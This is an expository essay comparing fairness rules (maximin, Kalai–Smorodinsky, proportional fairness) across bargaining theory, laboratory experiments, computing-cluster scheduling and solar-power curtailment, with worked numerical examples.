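Requiring equal utilities can give up far more total utility. Suppose the buyer's value for the item is at least *p* with probability 1/*p*, for every *p* from 1 to a million. The item is then worth 14.8 to the buyer on average, but the seller expects exactly 1 at any price in that range and can never expect more. Equal utilities therefore cap the total at 2, a loss of at least 86%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets a price of about 0.94, which gives each side about 94% of its ideal, and the Nash solution sets a price of 1. Every buyer accepts either price, so neither rule loses any total utility.

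Babaioff and colleagues proved that both rules always keep at least half of the largest total that any truthful procedure can reach, and that neither can guarantee more in general. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps at least 85.1% under the common assumption that the seller's revenue is a concave function of the probability of a sale, which holds when the buyer's value has a uniform, exponential or normal distribution. It keeps at least 91.3% under another common assumption, that the buyer's value has a monotone hazard rate. A monotone hazard rate means that as the price rises, the buyers still willing to pay become no less likely to drop out at the next small increase.

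With many buyers, how much total utility a rule keeps depends on whether it treats them as one party or as separate ones. Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms*, analysed the sale of one item to *n* buyers whose values are independent draws from the same distribution. Their Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the seller and the buyers as a group the same share of their ideal utilities, and always keeps at least half of the maximum total utility. Their Nash solution, which maximises the product of the seller's utility and each buyer's utility, can keep almost none of it in large markets.

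Much of the difference comes from the number of buyers. With *n* buyers in the product, a 1% rise in the buyers' joint gain counts as much as an *n*% rise in the seller's revenue, so the Nash solution favours the buyers heavily. In the paper's worst case, many buyers share the highest possible value, and an auction among them would push the price up to that value and leave them with nothing. Benefiting buyers in this case means handing out the item nearly at random, so it usually goes to someone who values it much less than others do.

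The paper concludes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is more robust than the Nash solution. Its results support a narrower claim, because a version of the Nash solution that multiplies the seller's revenue by the buyers' joint gain also keeps at least half of the maximum total utility. Much of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's advantage comes from the choice to treat the buyers as a single agent.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

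A worst-case bound holds for every problem of its kind, but it doesn't show how often losses come close to it. For 11 agents with equal ideals, the bounds allow losses of 69.4% under maximin and 48.5% under proportional fairness. The chain of 10 links, which has 11 users, loses 45% under maximin and 8.2% under proportional fairness.

Some worst cases occur only at sizes that no real problem reaches. In the auction where the Nash solution does badly, the highest value grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of buyers. Giving the item away at random is worth about 0.9 on average, and every efficient outcome totals at least as much. The loss therefore cannot reach one half with fewer than about 200,000 buyers, and reaching 90% would take a number of buyers with more than 130 digits. The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on an auction with a few hundred bidders.

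The same paper shows that the shape of the distribution matters. If values meet the earlier condition on revenue and their hazard rate falls instead of rising, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the largest total, and the Nash solution keeps at least (*n* − 1)/*n*. With 10 buyers, these bounds are 91% and 90%.

Studies of particular systems give a better idea of ordinary losses. *Tight Bounds* cites Dickerson and colleagues (2014), who showed that the price of fairness is small in the standard model of kidney exchange. It also cites Hasankhani and Khademi (2022), who modelled the US heart transplant system and found that proportional fairness gave up less total utility than max-min fairness.

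A planner who knows the feasible set does not need a bound, because they can compute the exact loss from the fair outcome and the utilitarian optimum. Bounds are more useful to someone who must commit to a rule before knowing which problems it will be applied to. The first things to find out in that case are the number of agents, the spread of their ideals and the size of the largest indivisible item.

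## Can one agent's utility be compared with another's?

Suppose we double agent 1's utility numbers in the machine-hours example, so that each of its 40 usable hours counts as 6 units instead of 3. Maximin then cuts agent 1's share of the machine from 25 hours to 14.3, which gives both agents 85.7 units. Agent 1 still gets 28.6 hours under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and 40 under proportional fairness.

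Whether the doubling should matter depends on what it means. If agent 1's benefit has only been recorded in units half the size, the agents themselves haven't changed, and maximin has no good reason to move 10.7 hours. If each hour actually does agent 1 twice as much good, agent 1 needs fewer hours to be as well off as agent 2, and the other two rules fail to account for a relevant difference. *Solidarity and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions* (Yoshihara, 2005) distinguishes these cases as a change of utility units and a change of utility intensity. Scale invariance requires the allocation to stay the same in both cases.

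### What each rule has to compare

Economists including Amartya Sen and Kevin Roberts classified rules by the comparisons of utility they need. They tested whether a rule needs one kind of comparison by transforming the utility numbers in a way that can change it, then checking whether the rule's choice changes. Adding a constant to one agent's numbers can change comparisons of levels, such as "agent 1 is worse off than agent 2", but leaves every gain the same size. Multiplying one agent's numbers by a constant can also change comparisons of gains, such as "agent 1 gains more from this hour than agent 2 loses".

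The table gives agent 1's hours after three such changes. In the last row the baseline rises by 20 too.

| Agent 1's utility numbers | Maximin | Largest total | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25 | 40 | 28.6 | 40 |
| Doubled | 14.3 | 40 | 28.6 | 40 |
| Divided by six | 40 | 0 | 28.6 | 40 |
| Raised by 20 | 20 | 40 | 28.6 | 40 |

Maximin only requires comparing utility levels across agents. If we replace every utility *u* by −1/*u*, the sizes of the gains change but the same agent is worse off in each allocation, so maximin still gives 25 hours to agent 1. The allocation with the largest total utility depends on the sizes of gains, so agent 1's share under it falls from 40 hours to 36.6. Kalai's egalitarian solution also compares gains, measured from the baseline, so the added 20 units don't change its result but the doubling does.

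Except at α = 0 and α = 1, the α-fair rules need more than comparisons of levels and gains between agents. They need a common unit and a zero point that means the same thing for everyone. With α = 2, for example, adding 20 units to both agents' utilities raises agent 1's share from 36.6 hours to 39.7, although it leaves every comparison of levels or gains between the two agents unchanged.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and proportional fairness do not require comparing one agent's utility with another's. They do require comparing the sizes of each agent's own gains, which Nash's construction of utility from gambles makes possible.

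### Why a rule without comparisons needs a reference point

Utilities that cannot be compared between agents carry too little information to rank outcomes. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) cites a classic impossibility result to this effect, crediting it to Sen and others.

Suppose a planner ranks any two outcomes using only the two agents' utilities in those outcomes, and the ranking must not change when either agent's utility is given a new zero or unit. If agent 1 prefers outcome A and agent 2 prefers outcome B, we can rescale agent 1's utilities so that A is 1 and B is 0, and agent 2's so that A is 0 and B is 1. Every disagreement between the agents can be rescaled to this same pair, (1, 0) against (0, 1), so the planner must settle every disagreement in the same way.

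The planner can't treat every disagreement between the agents as a tie, because (1, 1) and (2, 2) would then both tie with (0, 3), and so with each other, although both agents prefer (2, 2). The planner must therefore always side with the same agent. In the machine-hours example, this means giving agent 1 either 40 hours or none.

A ranking that always sides with one agent meets the conditions that Matt and colleagues give, though they state the result as if no ranking did. The theorem therefore also needs a condition that excludes dictators. Their independence condition, which differs from Nash's axiom of the same name, requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on any third.

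A baseline is such a third outcome, and including it is enough to avoid the result. Agent 1's gain over the baseline is 1.6 times as large at (120, 60) as at (75, 75), and agent 2's is 0.8 times as large. Changing units does not affect these ratios. The Nash product is therefore 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as large at (120, 60), so it ranks that outcome higher.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also uses the ideal point. The smaller of the two agents' shares of their ideal gains is 0.625 at (75, 75) and 0.6 at (120, 60), so the rule ranks (75, 75) higher, reversing the earlier ranking. Without a way to compare the agents' utilities, the choice between the outcomes depends on which reference points the planner accepts.

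### Two objections

Chen and Hooker, in their summary of fairness criteria, count a "strong interpersonal noncomparability assumption" against proportional fairness, because judgements of fairness seem to depend on comparing one agent's utility with another's.

In *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986), the economist John Roemer objected more broadly to this use of bargaining theory because it is welfarist, meaning it relies on utilities alone. The objection applies to maximin on utilities as much as to the other two rules, since measuring utilities in the same units doesn't restore the information about goods, needs and rights that they leave out.

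In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, De Clippel (2009) describes several problems that have the same utilities but differ in almost everything else. In one, two people divide $4, and each gets 1 unit of utility per dollar. In another, the largest payments available include $16 to the first person or $4 to the second, and the first person gets a quarter of a unit per dollar. In a third, they divide four apples and four bananas. One cares only about the number of pieces, and the other wants apples and bananas in equal numbers.

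If the agents may use lotteries, the reachable utilities in all three problems are those that add up to at most 4, so every rule in this comparison selects (2, 2). That means $2 each in the first problem and, in the second, a coin toss that gives either $16 to one person or $4 to the other. In the third, it can mean two apples and two bananas each. De Clippel sees no straightforward argument for requiring the three answers to match, and so rejects the requirement as a starting assumption.

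De Clippel derives Nash's solution without assuming that the choice depends on utilities alone. If we restate Nash's axioms in terms of actual goods and preferences, and add that preferences over impossible outcomes should not affect the choice, the Nash solution is again the only one that satisfies them, and the dependence on utilities alone follows. The same approach works for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only if the agents may bargain over more than one good.

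This answer works well for bargaining theory but less well for distributive justice, where people may disagree with the restated axioms too, because facts other than preferences can matter. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied to Roemer in the same issue of *Ethics*. *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (Scanlon 1986) argued that the focus on welfare in the axioms Roemer discussed was less extreme than Roemer suggested, and raised further problems for theories that measure advantage by resources.

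### Proxies, entitlements and responsibility

One reply to Chen and Hooker is that planners rarely have utilities to compare. Matt and colleagues study electricity grids that cannot carry all the solar power homes produce at midday, so the operator must order some homes to cut back. The operator knows how many kilowatts each home generates but not what a kilowatt is worth to the household. Applying maximin to kilowatts would mean using a proxy as if it were welfare. A rule that does not depend on the units at least avoids errors about them.

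Another reply is that the moral judgment can be made in choosing the reference points. Matt and colleagues show that several existing schemes for cutting back solar power are the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with different baselines and ideals. Suppose home A could generate 10 kilowatts and home B could generate 4. Each home uses 2 kilowatts itself, and the grid can carry 5 kilowatts of exports in total.

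| Baseline | Ideal | A's exports | B's exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generation | All the home could generate | 4.4 kW | 0.6 kW |
| The home's own use | All the home could generate | 4 kW | 1 kW |
| The home's own use | Own use plus the same export allowance for everyone | 3 kW | 2 kW |

The first row favours the home with more panels. The second guarantees that each home can run its own appliances and divides only the surplus. The third gives every home the same claim on the grid, whatever it has installed, and B can export all it has to spare. An operator can explain any of these choices to the public more easily than a table of households' utilities.

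But in the third row the ideal gains are equal, so the rule is the same as maximin on exports and brings back the comparison it was meant to avoid. The rule also compares the agents in the other two rows, where it treats A's full range of 8 or 10 kilowatts as mattering exactly as much as B's range of 2 or 4. Reference points have the advantage of making the comparison explicit and open to argument, but it still has to be defended.

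Yoshihara replies with an argument about responsibility that draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that society should compensate people for low skills but not for tastes they have developed themselves. Someone who learns to enjoy only expensive wine gets less welfare from the same income, and it isn't obvious that others should make up the difference. On this view, a rule should ignore how intensely people enjoy things, which is part of what scale invariance requires.

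Low skill is harder to accommodate. Yoshihara had already proved that no bargaining solution can both ignore intensities and guarantee that nobody loses when some people's skills improve. The 2005 paper shows that the Nash solution is the only efficient and symmetric solution that ignores intensities and meets a weaker guarantee. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only such solution that meets a different weaker guarantee, which Yoshihara finds less appealing.

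This defence depends on why utilities differ. It works for differences in taste, less well for differences in skill, and not at all for illness, for which people are usually not responsible.

### Grapefruit, avocados and vitamins

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested whether people make this distinction. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, mainly aged 18 to 23, who answered an extra question at the end of their entrance examination. Each respondent got one problem and had five minutes to choose the most just division from a short list.

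In the first problem, Jones and Smith must divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and they care only about how much of a certain vitamin they get. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado. Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from either. Smith should clearly get the avocados, so the question is how many grapefruit Jones should get.

If Jones gets *x* grapefruit, Jones has 100*x* milligrams and Smith has 50(24 − *x*). Maximin equalises these at *x* = 8, with 800 milligrams each. The most either person could get is 1,200 milligrams, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same division. The product of the two amounts is proportional to *x*(24 − *x*), which rises up to *x* = 12, so proportional fairness gives Jones all the grapefruit.

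In a second version, Smith extracts only 20 milligrams from each fruit, and the three rules give different answers. Maximin gives Jones 4 grapefruit, to make up for Smith's worse metabolism. Kalai–Smorodinsky still gives Jones 8 and proportional fairness still gives Jones 12, because the change only rescales Smith's utility. In a third version, Smith extracts 9.1 milligrams, and maximin leaves Jones with 2 grapefruit.

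Yaari and Bar-Hillel also wrote versions about taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either (20 cents in another version). The two are in the same income-tax bracket. The formulas are the same as in the vitamin problems, so each rule gives the same division. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each rule's division, with Jones's number of grapefruit in brackets.

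| Problem | Respondents | Maximin | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Proportional fairness | Other divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, 50 mg | 163 | 82% (8) | 82% (8) | 2% (12) | 16% |
| Needs, 20 mg | 146 | 82% (4) | 7% (8) | 3% (12) | 8% |
| Needs, 9.1 mg | 52 | 38% (2) | 6% (8) | 12% (12) | 44% |
| Tastes, 50 cents | 122 | 28% (8) | 28% (8) | 35% (12) | 37% |
| Tastes, 20 cents | 102 | 6% (4) | 28% (8) | 47% (12) | 19% |

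When the fruit met a need, most people compensated Smith for a poor metabolism, as maximin requires. But when Smith got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, Jones would have had to give up 10 of the 12 grapefruit to raise Smith from 109 milligrams to 200, and most respondents didn't choose that division. Over a quarter split the grapefruit evenly and gave Smith all the avocados. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expected maximin to lose its remaining support if Smith got even less from each fruit.

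When the problem was about taste, few people compensated Smith for caring less about the fruit. The most popular division in both taste problems was the one that proportional fairness selects. It isn't clear that proportional fairness explains the choice, because this division, which gives Jones all the grapefruit, also produces the largest total and is the outcome of a market in which each person starts with half of everything. In the 50-cent problem, a further 24% gave Jones 9 grapefruit, which both bargaining rules select if the baseline is an even split of the fruit instead of nothing.

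No single rule that uses only utilities can match these answers, since the two problems have identical numbers. A defender of such a rule could say that the numbers mean different things in the two cases, and apply maximin to needs and another rule to tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel object that most real problems mix the two. Their example is a sculptor who requires very expensive materials, which could be a need, a taste, or part of being a productive sculptor.

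Even fixing what utility means isn't enough. In another problem, Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, but can use it only with half as much of a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. Each fruit contains 100 milligrams of its vitamin. This problem has exactly the same set of reachable utilities as the original, and both are about needs.

This time only 37% of 110 respondents chose 800 milligrams each, down from 82%, and 38% chose the proportionally fair (1,200, 600), up from 2%. One of the original options was missing by mistake, but only 8% had chosen it before. The change may be due to how the fruit is divided. In the new problem, (1,200, 600) gives Jones and Smith six avocados each and gives Jones the grapefruit, which Smith cannot use, so they split evenly the only fruit both need. In the original problem, (1,200, 600) gives Jones all the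 fruit that both could use.

The popularity of equal numbers should also be interpreted with caution. In another version of the problem, Jones believes that grapefruit contain 100 milligrams of the vitamin and avocados none, while Smith believes that both contain 50, and nobody knows the true amounts. About half of the 145 respondents still gave Jones 8 grapefruit, so that each man got 800 milligrams by his own estimate, even though their beliefs cannot both be right. A group of 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think about the problem, gave similar answers.

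People seem ready to equalise any two numbers in the same unit. The list of answers also stated how many milligrams each person would get, which made equality easy to spot. This habit may explain some of maximin's support in the first two vitamin problems, but it can't explain why equality was so much less popular when the problem was about tastes.

### Bargaining for real money

People who judge a division between strangers have nothing at stake, but laboratory experiments show what people agree to when they divide money between themselves. In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) paid 60 male undergraduates to bargain face to face in pairs, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. Pairs that failed to agree got only a dollar each for taking part.

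The first ten pairs divided a dollar. The next ten also divided a dollar, but one player could receive at most 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips that were worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent to the other. The table measures utility in money and lists the player with no limit or with the more valuable chips first.

| Condition | Maximin | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Proportional fairness | What all ten pairs did |
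|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| One player limited to 60¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 62.5¢, 37.5¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| Chips worth 2¢ and 1¢ | 40¢, 40¢ | 60¢, 30¢ | 60¢, 30¢ | 40¢, 40¢ |

Only maximin fits all three rows. The second condition counts against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because the players ignored what one of them could no longer get. The third counts against scale invariance, since Kalai–Smorodinsky and proportional fairness both satisfy it and would have split the chips evenly.

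A dollar may not be worth the same to two people, and players may differ in their attitudes to risk. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, removed the second problem by having players bargain over lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise won nothing. If we set the utility of the prize at 1 and of winning nothing at 0, a player's expected utility is the chance of winning, whatever that player's attitude to risk.

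Each player bargained anonymously by computer in four games against different opponents. In some games one player could get at most 60% of the tickets, and in some the prizes were unequal. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. The predictions and results below are player 1's percentage of the tickets minus player 2's.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2 | Proportional fairness | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Maximin on expected money | Average, both prizes known | Average, own prize known |
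|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1, $1 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew both prizes gave more tickets to the one with the smaller prize. This brought their expected winnings most of the way to equality in the third game, but less than half of the way in the fourth. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly in every game, as proportional fairness predicts. The 21.6 in the last row is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky prediction, but the second row shows that the limit alone changed hardly any agreements. Individual agreements in the fourth game also varied widely.

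Uninformed players may have split the tickets evenly because the tickets were the only thing they could both see, so the even split doesn't prove that they follow Nash's axioms. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, raised this possibility themselves and ran a new experiment to answer questions left open by the earlier ones. Players systematically violated scale invariance even when they had only partial information.

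A larger and more recent comparison had broadly similar results. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, recruited 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold to the experimenters for real money. The 12 versions of the game varied the number of eggs per hen, the tax on high earnings and the number of hens each player kept if the talks failed. Players could chat, and an on-screen calculator showed what both would earn from any division.

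In one version, one player's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, and each player would keep 30 hens if they reached no agreement. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each player 75 hens, so the player with the more productive hens earns 150 units of money and the other earns 75. The most common agreement gave 50 hens to the player with the more productive hens and 100 to the other, so each earned 100 units.

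Another version used a milder form of Nydegger and Owen's limit, with equal hens and a 66% tax on one player's earnings above 75 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts about 9 hens to the untaxed player, but the vast majority of pairs in both cities still took 75 each.

Navarro and Veszteg found support for efficiency, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity in bargainers' agreements, but rejected scale invariance, the axiom that rules out comparing one agent's utility with another's. No rule can satisfy all five axioms. Equal earnings were the most frequent agreement, and both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted outcomes poorly.

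Players also accepted equality only up to a point. In one version, the stronger player could earn 180 units by walking away and the other could earn 30, and about half of the agreements still left a player with less than they could have earned without a deal. Some stronger players accepted 100 units each, giving up 44% of their guaranteed earnings. Equal earnings became rare when they would have cost a player 62% or more of that guaranteed amount.

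The agreements were closest on average to a rule that Navarro and Veszteg call "deal-me-out". It divides earnings equally unless that would leave a player worse off than walking away, in which case that player gets exactly the walk-away amount and the other gets the rest. In these games, this amounts to maximin with a guarantee that nobody gets less than at the disagreement point.

Comparing outcomes is unusually easy in the laboratory because participants are paid in the same currency, can see each other's earnings and got their advantages by chance. The results show that people compare outcomes when they can, but give little reason to think that people could agree on how to compare health with income, or one household's electricity with another's.

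People do not always prefer equality when the amounts are visible. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked outsiders for the morally best split of a fixed amount. In one study the two parties negotiated with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in another they could trade with a third party instead. The judgements overwhelmingly favoured the party in the stronger position, and classic bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the same kind of advantage appeared in a donation, without bargaining, the judgements favoured the disadvantaged party instead.

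## Three allocations where the rules part

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what counts as utility and what players get if they fail to agree. Engineers who apply the rules to computer clusters, electricity grids or prediction models have to make both decisions themselves, and those decisions can change the allocation as much as the choice of rule does.

### Sharing a computing cluster

The users of a computing cluster share a pool of machines, but their tasks need processors and memory in different proportions. Splitting everything evenly therefore leaves each user with resources it cannot use. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a rule for this problem in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011).

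"Dominant Resource Fairness" uses an example cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of user A's tasks takes 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's takes 3 processors and 1 GB. Both users have unlimited work and can run fractions of a task. If A runs *y* tasks and B runs *z*, the processors require *y* + 3*z* ≤ 9 and the memory requires 4*y* + *z* ≤ 18. If each had the cluster alone, A would run out of memory after 4.5 tasks and B would run out of processors after 3. If utility is the number of tasks, the ideal point is therefore (4.5, 3).

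| Rule | Tasks for A and B | Shares of their ideals | Idle memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | (2.25, 2.25) | 50%, 75% | 6.75 GB |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3, 2) | 66.7%, 66.7% | 4 GB |
| Proportional fairness | (4.09, 1.64) | 90.9%, 54.5% | None |

All three allocations use every processor, so nobody could run more tasks on the idle memory alone.

A user's dominant resource is the one that each of their tasks uses the largest fraction of. One of A's tasks uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One of B's tasks uses 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. Dominant resource fairness gives both users the same fraction of their dominant resources and makes that fraction as large as possible. This means setting 2*y*/9 equal to *z*/3 and maximising both, which gives A 3 tasks and B 2, so each user gets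 two thirds of their dominant resource.

This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome because a user alone on the cluster runs out of its dominant resource first. Its ideal number of tasks therefore uses all of that resource, and two thirds of the resource supports two thirds of those tasks.

A scheduler can reach this outcome without solving equations by always giving the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share, as Stoica and Ghodsi (2018) describe in *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters*. If A goes first, its share rises to 2/9, so B gets the next task and rises to 1/3. A then rises to 4/9, B to 2/3 and A to 2/3, and the processors run out. Stoica and Ghodsi call this rule the de facto scheduler in Hadoop and Mesos, two systems for running clusters.

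The maximin allocation, unlike a user's dominant share, depends on what counts as one task. Suppose B packages its tasks in pairs, so that each pair takes 6 processors and 2 GB. Maximin then gives A 1.29 tasks and B 1.29 pairs, or 2.57 of B's original tasks. A had 2.25 tasks before the change, and could run that many on half the cluster.

Zarchy, Hay and Schapira's *Capturing Resource Tradeoffs in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation* compares leximin on task counts with the Nash product when users can run the same task in several ways. With no restriction on users' needs, the Nash product gives each user resources they like at least as much as any other user's or an even split of everything, whereas leximin can fail on both counts. Leximin does better when every way of running a task takes the same total amount of resources.

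### Lying about what a task needs

A scheduler relies on what users report, and some users exploit this. Stoica and Ghodsi mention a company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example at 80% utilisation. Users ran empty loops to reach the target.

The third answer in the cluster table also comes from a market. Each user starts with half of every resource, and the two trade at prices that match supply and demand. Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Stoica and Ghodsi note that it maximises the product of the dominant shares. Each user's dominant share is their number of tasks divided by a constant, so the equilibrium also maximises the product of the task counts and is therefore proportionally fair.

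Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no user can gain by misreporting its needs under dominant resource fairness, whereas users can gain by doing so in the equal-incomes market. Stoica and Ghodsi illustrate this with an example in which B claims that its tasks need 2 GB each instead of 1. The table extends their example to larger lies and counts the tasks each user can really run.

| Memory B claims per task | Market: tasks for A and B | Dominant resource fairness: tasks for A and B |
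|---|---|---|
| 1 GB (true) | (4.09, 1.64) | (3, 2) |
| 2 GB | (3.6, 1.8) | (3, 2) |
| 4 GB | (2.25, 2.25) | (2.7, 1.8) |
| 6 GB | (2.25, 1.5) | (2.25, 1.5) |

B gains from the lie because it changes prices. Suppose each user's half of the cluster is worth 1 unit of money. With honest reports, a processor costs 1/5 and a gigabyte costs 1/90. When B claims to need 2 GB per task, memory seems scarcer, so its price rises to 1/36 and the price of a processor falls to 1/6. Because B spends most of its money on processors, its share of them rises from 54.5% to 60%, and it leaves the extra memory unused.

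Under dominant resource fairness, B cannot run more tasks by lying. If the lie lowers the common share or leaves it unchanged, B gets no larger a fraction of the processors than before, so it cannot run more tasks. If the lie raises the common share, A gets more of everything, including the resource that ran out under honest reports, so less of that resource remains for B. This argument assumes that every user needs some of each resource. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) drops that assumption and also proves that users cannot gain by lying as a group.

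A user needs to know something about the other users to lie profitably in the market. B does best by claiming 4 GB, which raises its output by 37.5%, but claiming 6 GB leaves it worse off than telling the truth. Where jobs come and go constantly, the best lie would be harder to work out than in this example.

In the machine-hours example, agent 1 could gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule by overstating its work. That lie is impossible in the cluster model because every user has unlimited work, so each user's ideal is always all of its dominant resource.

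Dominant resource fairness and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule differ when work is limited. In the original machine-hours example, dominant resource fairness gives the agents equal hours until agent 1 runs out of work, so they get 40 and 60. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 28.6 and 71.4. Dominant resource fairness is hard to manipulate partly because it measures shares against the whole cluster, which everybody can observe, rather than against what each user says it could use.

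### What the cluster rule gives up

Adding resources can hurt a user. If the memory doubles to 36 GB, A's ideal doubles to 9 tasks while B's stays at 3. Dominant resource fairness then gives (4.5, 1.5), so B loses half a task. Proportional fairness gives the same allocation, and B also loses under that rule. Maximin on task counts stays at (2.25, 2.25), since it satisfies strong monotonicity.

Parkes and colleagues find that dominant resource fairness can also produce as little as roughly 1/*m* of the largest possible total utility, where *m* is the number of resources and a user's utility is its usable dominant share. Suppose one user needs only processors, another needs only memory, and 100 others need equal fractions of both. The rule gives each of the 102 users 1/101 of its dominant resource, for a total of about 1.01. Giving all the processors to the first user and all the memory to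 the second would produce a total of 2.

Parkes and colleagues prove that the same loss can occur under any rule that is strategyproof, that leaves nobody worse off than under an even split, or that ensures nobody prefers another user's resources. Proportional fairness has the last two properties. In the example, it gives each specialist 1/51 and each of the others 1/102, for a total of 1.02.

*Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) lists uniform pools of resources, infinite divisibility and identical tasks within each job as simplifying assumptions of the original model. Without divisibility, users in the small example can run only whole tasks. The efficient outcomes are then (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 3), and all three rules choose (3, 2). In a cluster ten times as large, the rules choose differently again. Maximin with leximin tie-breaking gives (24, 22), the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule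 gives (30, 20) and proportional fairness gives (39, 17).

Parkes and colleagues show that when tasks are indivisible, no rule can be Pareto efficient, give every user at least what an even split would, and also be strategyproof, meaning that users can't gain by lying.

### Curtailing solar power

The cluster rule takes its reference points from the machines, but an electricity grid operator has to choose its own. Three of the four solar schemes that Matt and colleagues fit into the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula appear above. The fourth cuts every home by the same amount.

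The table applies all four rules to the same two homes. Home A could generate 10 kilowatts (kW) and home B could generate 4 kW. Each home uses 2 kW, and together they can export up to 5 kW. The last column gives the extra power A could generate under each rule if it installed another 2 kW of panels.

| Scheme | Baseline | Ideal | A and B generate | A's gain from new panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
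| Equal share of potential generation | No generation | All the home could generate | 6.4 and 2.6 kW | 0.3 kW |
| Equal share of potential exports | The home's own use | All the home could generate | 6 and 3 kW | 0.2 kW |
| Same export limit for every home | The home's own use | Own use plus a common allowance | 5 and 4 kW | 0 |
| Same cut for every home | Potential generation minus a common cut | All the home could generate | 7.5 and 1.5 kW | 1 kW |

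Equal cuts are the hardest on the smaller home. Each home loses 2.5 kW, which leaves B unable to cover its own use while A exports 5.5 kW. The scheme can also be impossible to apply. If the grid could carry no exports, the homes would have to cut 10 kW between them, and B does not have 5 kW to cut.

The formula does not establish Matt and colleagues' conclusion that the schemes share the same axioms and differ only in their reference points. It fits any efficient outcome that gives every home more than its baseline, if each home's ideal gain is set at, say, twice its gain under that outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms apply when the ideal point comes from the feasible set, as it does when each home's ideal is all it could generate. The common export limit amounts to maximin on exports and the equal cut is the equal-loss rule, and neither is scale-invariant.

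### The Walenstadt simulation

Matt and colleagues tested the four schemes on a model of a neighbourhood in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt, with six connection points (buses) and five homes that both produce and consume power. Solar exports raise the voltage on the line, which must stay within 5% of nominal. The outside grid supplies power at 4.6% above nominal, so there is little room for solar exports at midday. The model recalculates the limits every 15 minutes over an artificial day, using generation and demand curves scaled to the real homes.

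They also simulated the utilitarian rule, which minimises the total power cut, and the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the homes' exports. At noon, each of the four schemes divided the cuts according to its reference points. The utilitarian rule cut homes very unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation, and the Nash rule also cut them unequally by distance.

In a simplified case that shows why distance matters, two homes could each export 6 kW, and the line can take a voltage rise of 9 units. Each kilowatt raises the voltage by 1 unit if it comes from the near home and by 3 if it comes from the far home.

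| Rule | Near home's exports | Far home's exports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 kW | 1 kW | 7 kW |
| Nash product (proportional fairness) | 4.5 kW | 1.5 kW | 6 kW |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, and maximin on exports | 2.25 kW | 2.25 kW | 4.5 kW |

The Nash rule gives each home half of the voltage rise, so the far home can export a third as much as the near one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not account for distance, which loses 36% of the power the line could have carried. Matt and colleagues list minimising curtailment among the operator's goals and note that some laws require it.

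The simulation treats each decision separately, so under the Nash or utilitarian rule the same distant home would lose out every sunny noon. A rule that tracked each home's losses over time could share them differently. Matt and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Does the grid need the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule?

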